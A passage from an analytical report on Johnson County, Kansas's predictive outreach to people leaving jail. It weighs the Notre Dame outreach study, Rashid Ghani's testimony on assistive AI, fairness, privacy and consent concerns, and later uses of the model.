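The published results do not break down the effects by race, and a useful breakdown would need a larger trial. For a group that made up a fifth of the high tier, the standard error of the estimated effect on bookings would be around 10 percentage points.

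The preprint appeared in September 2025, more than four years after the January 2021 data extract that it describes as the most recent. It still contains two notes in which co-authors ask for a passage on equity and ethics goals and for the names of the funders. It also gives two different sizes for the trial. The text gives 3,221 participants between May 2019 and January 2020, but the sample sizes in its table add up to 1,523. Nine monthly lists of 100 names in each group could include at most 1,800 people, so only the smaller number fits those dates.

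The larger number may include people who joined later and had not yet completed a year of follow-up. That would also fit the researchers' account that clinicians replaced the door knock with a letter for safety reasons during the pandemic. This change would have come after the January 2020 list.

### The Notre Dame study of outreach after the jail screen

The county already had another outreach program, which did not use the model. The jail began using its mental health screen in November 2016. From March 2017, mental health center staff called county residents whose answers suggested serious mental illness, usually within a day of their release. *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach* (Batistich, Evans and Phillips, 2021), a study from the University of Notre Dame's Lab for Economic Opportunities (LEO), evaluated this program.

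They had no randomized control group, but only Johnson County residents could receive the calls, and about a third of the people in their sample lived in two neighboring counties. This allowed a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among residents with the change among non-residents:

effect = (residents after − residents before) − (non-residents after − non-residents before).

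The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' rates of return equally, such as a new jail policy. The result is valid only if, without outreach, both rates would have changed by the same amount.

The sample was 3,518 people who had screened positive. Staff tried to contact 95 percent of eligible residents, reached about 44 percent, and connected 27 percent to care. The outreach itself cost an average of about $15 per person.

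| Time since release | Effect of outreach | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | −7.8 points | 3.2 | −14.1 to −1.5 |
| 180 days | −9.9 points | 4.3 | −18.3 to −1.5 |
| 360 days | −7.6 points | 4.7 | −16.8 to +1.6 |

In its summary, LEO reports a reduction of 9 percentage points at 360 days, based on a smaller sample with 2,500 eligible people. The study appeared in the *Journal of Urban Economics* as *Reducing the burden of mental illness on the criminal justice system* (2025). According to Results for America's *Brief Jail Mental Health Screen (BJMHS)* (2025), the published estimate is 12 points at 180 days, and the effect largely lasted for at least a year. Johnson County announced that the Notre Dame research had confirmed a significant reduction in returns to jail. The 2021 figures support this for the first six months, but at one year the interval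 includes zero.

Among people with a negative screen, whom nobody called, the rates for residents and non-residents changed by nearly the same amount, which supports the design. A weakness is that only four months of screening results, covering 432 residents, were available from before outreach began. In those months, residents were about 7 points more likely than non-residents to return within 60 days, after adjustment for their characteristics. The gap then disappeared, which accounts for nearly all of the estimated 60-day effect. When Batistich and colleagues looked at everyone who entered the jail in the preceding year, whatever their mental health, they found similar rates for residents and non-residents. If the early gap was partly chance, the estimate is larger than the true effect of the calls.

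The results for people with no history of mental health care also need caution. Their estimated rate of return within 180 days fell by 34 points, although outreach connected only 16 percent of them to care. Connections to care alone cannot explain such a large drop, and the estimate is based on just 427 people.

The Notre Dame results are compatible with the trial's, though they look much stronger. At one year, the estimates for bookings differ by 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 6.5. The trial's interval easily includes a 9-point reduction.

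Differences in timing and in the counties covered are also reasons to expect different effects. The jail-screen calls came within days of release, when a person may have lost touch with a doctor or run out of medication. The model's list came out once a month and could include people who had been home for weeks or longer. The Notre Dame follow-up ended in November 2019, before the pandemic. It also counted bookings in three counties, while the trial counted only those in Johnson County.

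The two studies differ most in what they compared. Batistich and colleagues estimated the effect of starting outreach where released people had received none. By the time of the trial, the jail-screen calls had been running for two years, and people in the control group could still receive them. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore measured what a second program added to the first. A county that does not yet follow up with people leaving its jail would learn more from Batistich and colleagues' estimate, despite the study's weaker design, because the county's starting point would be closer to Johnson County's in early 2017.

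## Ghani's argument for AI that helps rather than punishes

Ghani cited the Johnson County project in Congress before the field trial had produced any results. In February 2020, during the trial's follow-up year, he told an AI task force of the House Committee on Financial Services that AI had a lot of potential in tackling social problems (Ghani, 2020, *Equitable Algorithms*). One of his examples was "reducing recidivism rates for people in need of mental health services", with a footnote to the 2018 conference paper by Bauman and colleagues. He used the same words and footnote before a Senate committee in September 2023 (Ghani, 2023, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*).

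The paper Ghani cited to senators in 2023 tested the model only on past bookings, so it could not show that using the model reduced recidivism. Ghani claimed only that it had the potential to do so, and on that reading the citation is fair. Trial results posted two years later did not settle whether the model reduces returns to jail, because the estimated effect on bookings was so uncertain.

The better evidence of reduced recidivism in the county comes from the calls that followed the jail screen, which did not use the model. Policy Research Associates' newsletter profile of the county describes the predictive list, then the jail-screen calls, and then a 23 percent decrease in recidivism among "people who received outreach", a phrase that could refer to either program. The figure is for the jail-screen calls.

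### The steps of the argument

Ghani starts from the premise that an AI system optimizes whatever its developers specify, so they have to decide what it should predict, which mistakes are worse than others, and by how much. Officials who decide without a computer make the same choices but rarely write them down. Ghani told the House that if a system repeats past discrimination, the people who designed it are to blame.

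In Johnson County, for example, the model's developers specified future jail bookings as the outcome to predict and precision at the top of the list as the measure of performance. They did not specify equal recall across racial groups, and the uncorrected list did not have it.

In his 2020 testimony, Ghani argues that the errors an audit should concentrate on depend on whether a prediction is used punitively, to impose a burden, or assistively, to offer a benefit. A bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan harms that person, so an audit should concentrate on false positives. For a loan forgiveness program, the audit should concentrate on false negatives, because the harm comes from overlooking someone in need. The testimony mentions Johnson County several pages earlier, in a list of examples of AI's potential. A year later, Lamba and colleagues, including Ghani, applied the distinction to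 the county and classed its outreach as assistive.

Ghani also warned both committees that a system built only for efficiency can leave behind people who are "more difficult or costly to help". According to Ban (2023), in *Data Analysis Leads to Better Treatment for Frequent Users of Social Services*, he told a meeting of county officials in Kansas in April 2023 that efficiency could mean helping the people who cost least to help, helping as many people as possible, or making the biggest difference for those who suffer the greatest inequities. A county has to choose among these goals, and he called the conversations about that choice uncomfortable.

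Many people at the top of the risk list have just left jail, so ranking by risk does not obviously skip the hard cases. The warning applies more to ranking people by how much a call would help them, which could drop those whose needs are too great for a call to meet. Rodolfa and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They ask how, if outreach turned out to work best at moderate risk, to divide effort between designing something better for the people at highest risk and calling those likely to respond.

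Finally, Ghani argues that a fair algorithm is not enough, because people may act on it unfairly or the help may work better for some groups than for others. He gives the example of a preventive diabetes treatment that works much better for people with a certain genetic background. Even unbiased predictions could then widen the gap in diabetes rates. He therefore says a government needs to test the whole system in a trial before deploying it and keep checking the outcomes afterwards. In 2020 he wanted existing regulators, rather than a new federal AI agency, to enforce this within their own fields. In 2023 he wanted public agencies to write similar requirements into their contracts with AI vendors.

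### The project against Ghani's five steps

Both testimonies set out five steps for building such a system, with slightly different wording. In 2020 the third step required developers to find and reduce biases, while in 2023 it required them to document all their design choices.

| Ghani's step | What the project did | What is missing from published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Define the goals with everyone affected | Worked with county agencies and mental health center staff | Any role for people who had been in jail or used the center |
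| Turn the goals into technical requirements | Chose bookings within a year, precision in the top 100 and equal recall by race | A direct measure of mental health |
| Build and document the system | Published its methods, code and racial audits | A fairness correction in the trial's lists |
| Validate it in a trial before deployment | Ran a randomized trial | A clear result on bookings, and effects by race |
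| Monitor it in use | Planned to monitor it | Results of any monitoring |

The first step is the weakest. Ghani told the House that the people affected by a model are the most important participants in deciding what counts as fair. Salomon and colleagues consulted government agencies when they designed the model's features, and the only stakeholders they name as reviewing the first lists are mental health center employees. Since 2022, a county workgroup has met monthly to refine an algorithm that identifies "familiar faces", people who keep returning to jail and crisis services. NACo's *Familiar Faces Initiative Case Study* lists programmers, epidemiologists, the outreach team, and staff from mental health, corrections and the county manager's office as members, but no clients.

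A role-play at the 2023 meeting gave an example of what they could add. A volunteer from Johnson County's substance abuse treatment program ran it, and a visiting official, playing a man just out of jail, could not get to his counseling appointment because he had no bus ticket. At the same meeting, Bob Tryanski, who directs behavioral health projects in neighboring Douglas County, urged counties to bring in people whom the system had failed. He added that such people sometimes stop being invited once they speak up. They could tell Johnson County how it feels to get a surprise visit from a mental health clinician after just coming home.

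Ghani's fourth step is to provide evidence that the system achieved the goals set in the first. The trial, the project's strongest point, provides that evidence if the goal was to bring people at high risk into care, but whether the system reduced bookings is still an open question. The preprint does not make fully clear which goals came first. One of the drafting notes left in it is a request to Ghani for a passage that weighs "efficiency, cost savings" against "improving outcomes and helping people".

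In his 2023 testimony, Ghani also asked for standards to compare an AI system with the human decisions it would replace. The Johnson County team tested its models against simple rules, but did not report testing them against lists made by caseworkers.

### The same list in other hands

Clinicians could use a list of people likely to be booked into jail to decide whom to offer help. A prosecutor could use the same list to argue against release before trial, and a police department could use it to decide whom to watch. Whether the list is used to help people depends on who acts on it, what they are allowed to do with it, and who enforces those limits.

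The project was initially closer to law enforcement than its later form suggests. Bauman describes the first list as a tool for the county's co-responders, some of whom worked inside police departments. Salomon and colleagues wanted criminal justice agencies to be able to offer the kind of help that hospitals give to frequent patients. They also planned to provide predicted lengths of jail stays as "another set of predictions to criminal justice agencies". Their purpose was to help, but an agency that receives such predictions could use them for other purposes.

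Errors would do much more harm if the scores were used to punish people. In the trial's control group, 49 percent of people in the high tier did not return to jail within a year. Calling people like them takes some staff time. If a court had detained everyone in that tier because of their scores, about half of the people it locked up would otherwise have stayed out of jail for the year. The fairness correction would not suit that use either, because equal recall does not ensure that the county wrongly flags people of each race at the same rate. If police watched the people on the list more closely, they would probably arrest more of them, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they were.

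Ghani's 2023 Senate testimony supports this reading of his distinction. He said that a system with good results in one context "might yield just the opposite in another", and he recommended that agencies buy AI for specific uses, partly to prevent misuse. For Johnson County, that would mean a written rule against using the list in policing, charging, bail and probation decisions. The published accounts describe strict agreements on how the researchers could use the data, but do not mention such a rule for the county's own agencies.

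The county already shares some information across that boundary. According to NACo, My Resource Connection notifies community supervision staff when one of their clients has contact with another agency. A case manager can see which agency it was and when the contact happened, but not why. A probation officer could use such a notice to offer help, or to start asking questions that the client would rather not answer.

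### Contact that nobody requested

The case for calling people who have not asked for help is that many of them will not ask. Rodolfa and colleagues found that only 10 of the 100 people with the highest risk scores in January 2019 had any contact with the mental health center in the following month. At the 2023 meeting, Ghani compared this with a project on HIV care in Cook County, Illinois. Staff there used to receive lists of patients who had not picked up a prescription in over a year and then scrambled to find them. They asked to be warned while patients were still in care, so that they could build a relationship first. Amanda Schwegler, a leader of Johnson County's crisis team, calls her department's approach "assertive outreach", in which staff do more as the risk rises and step in for people without friends or family to support them.

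Unrequested contact can also do harm. A person may be upset to learn that the county combined their health and jail records to single them out. A postcard or home visit from a mental health team can reveal something private to others in the household. Some people may then avoid the center or tell paramedics less. Rodolfa and colleagues note that some people could refuse contact, but the trial's outcomes did not include complaints, distress or loss of trust.

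The project had several safeguards. The researchers worked with de-identified data on secure servers under data use agreements, though they acknowledged that the data was detailed enough that someone might still identify people. Clinicians made the calls, and the county has a privacy officer who investigates possible breaches and trains staff. But de-identification mainly protects people from the researchers and outsiders. The county has to attach names to the list before anyone can make a call, so protection against misuse inside the county depends on the county's own rules.

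Consent is less well documented. Carnegie Mellon's ethics board approved the study, but the preprint's section on "Ethics approval and consent to participate" covers only the approval. The protocol number appears to date from 2021, and the trial began in 2019, so an earlier protocol may have covered the first lists. US research rules allow a board to waive consent for some low-risk studies, and this board may have done so. It is also unclear whether people could opt out of future lists, or whether callers explained how the county had chosen them.

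In *AI Answers*, a Carnegie Mellon University interview from the time of the Senate hearing, Ghani said the public's concerns include whether people have any recourse if they do not want to be part of an AI system. The crisis team could offer that recourse by asking people on the first call whether they want to stay on the list.

### Critics of prediction

Most published criticism of prediction in criminal justice concerns tools for courts, prisons and probation. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) warn in *Interventions over Predictions* that people may see such tools as a neutral cure for human bias, when their statistics can reproduce existing discrimination. Green (2018) criticizes the hope that risk assessments will lead to criminal justice reform. He also quotes the opposing view of several criminal defense organizations, which argued in 2017 that concerns about racial bias should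 guide the use of pretrial risk assessment rather than deter it.

Offering help avoids the worst of these dangers, but part of the criticism still applies because the Johnson County project tries to change what happens to selected individuals and leaves police and court practices as they are. Many of the bookings it predicts follow a missed court date, and Rodolfa and colleagues consider these among the easiest to prevent. A court could try to prevent them by sending reminders to every defendant, without ranking anyone. Ghani himself told the Senate that agencies often shop for AI without first asking whether it should be part of the solution.

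*A Line in the Sand*, a 2025 policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney from the nonprofit Center for Justice Innovation, makes roughly the same distinction as Ghani. It calls for a moratorium on any use of AI in the criminal legal system that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm, but would still allow predictions that help case managers see which clients need attention most urgently. It also suggests that "upstream" community programs, which try to prevent contact with the justice system, might be ideal places to develop AI.

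Clinicians' use of the Johnson County list seems to be permitted, but the moratorium would cover using the same scores to decide on detention. Adler and colleagues want even low-risk uses evaluated before deployment, at minimum with tests on representative real-world data. The county's project went well beyond that minimum. It is harder to judge whether a stored list of likely future inmates in itself poses a substantial risk of harm under their proposal, and the answer depends on the county's rules for access.

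### Later use in Kansas and elsewhere

In the summer of 2022, a new team of fellows worked with Johnson and Douglas Counties to predict behavioral health crises. Both counties' outreach teams relied on referrals at the time, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing the Impact of Behavioral Health Crises*. The group's *Supporting Proactive Outreach to People at Risk of Behavioral Health Crises* describes how the fellows used records from ambulances, mental health centers and emergency rooms to find people at high risk and help prevent deaths from suicide and overdose. Policy Research Associates later reported that Johnson County was piloting its predictive outreach for overdose and suicide risk, with the crisis team contacting people. Neither organization reports how accurate the predictions were or whether the outreach prevented deaths.

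This newer model fits the idea of assistive AI better than the original does. A suicide attempt or an overdose is itself a health emergency, whereas a booking also depends on police decisions. A list of people at risk of suicide would also be less useful to a prosecutor, although a leak could do more harm to the people on it.

There is little evidence of adoption beyond the two counties. The team released its code for reuse, and in 2017 Salomon and colleagues were working with a consortium of more than 130 jurisdictions on shared data systems. Dane County, Wisconsin, hosts a copy of Johnson County's 2021 presentation on its predictive work, *Data Driven Justice in Johnson County Kansas*. That shows interest in the approach, but not that Dane County built its own model.

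It is unclear whether the model is in regular use in Johnson County. Sullivan expected it to go into regular operation in 2018, but the trial didn't begin until 2019. Policy Research Associates, writing in 2022 or later, describes the predictive list as part of the county's normal work. In the preprint posted in September 2025, Rodolfa and colleagues still write of working "towards deployment for ongoing use", though much of their text seems to date from 2021.

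The crisis team may also have moved to a different ranking. NACo reports that in 2022 the team was contacting people identified by the "familiar faces" algorithm. Douglas County's version assigns set weights to events such as ambulance rides and emergency room visits, which sounds much simpler than a random forest. No public account from 2026 appears to confirm which ranking Johnson County now uses, or whether it applies the racial fairness correction.
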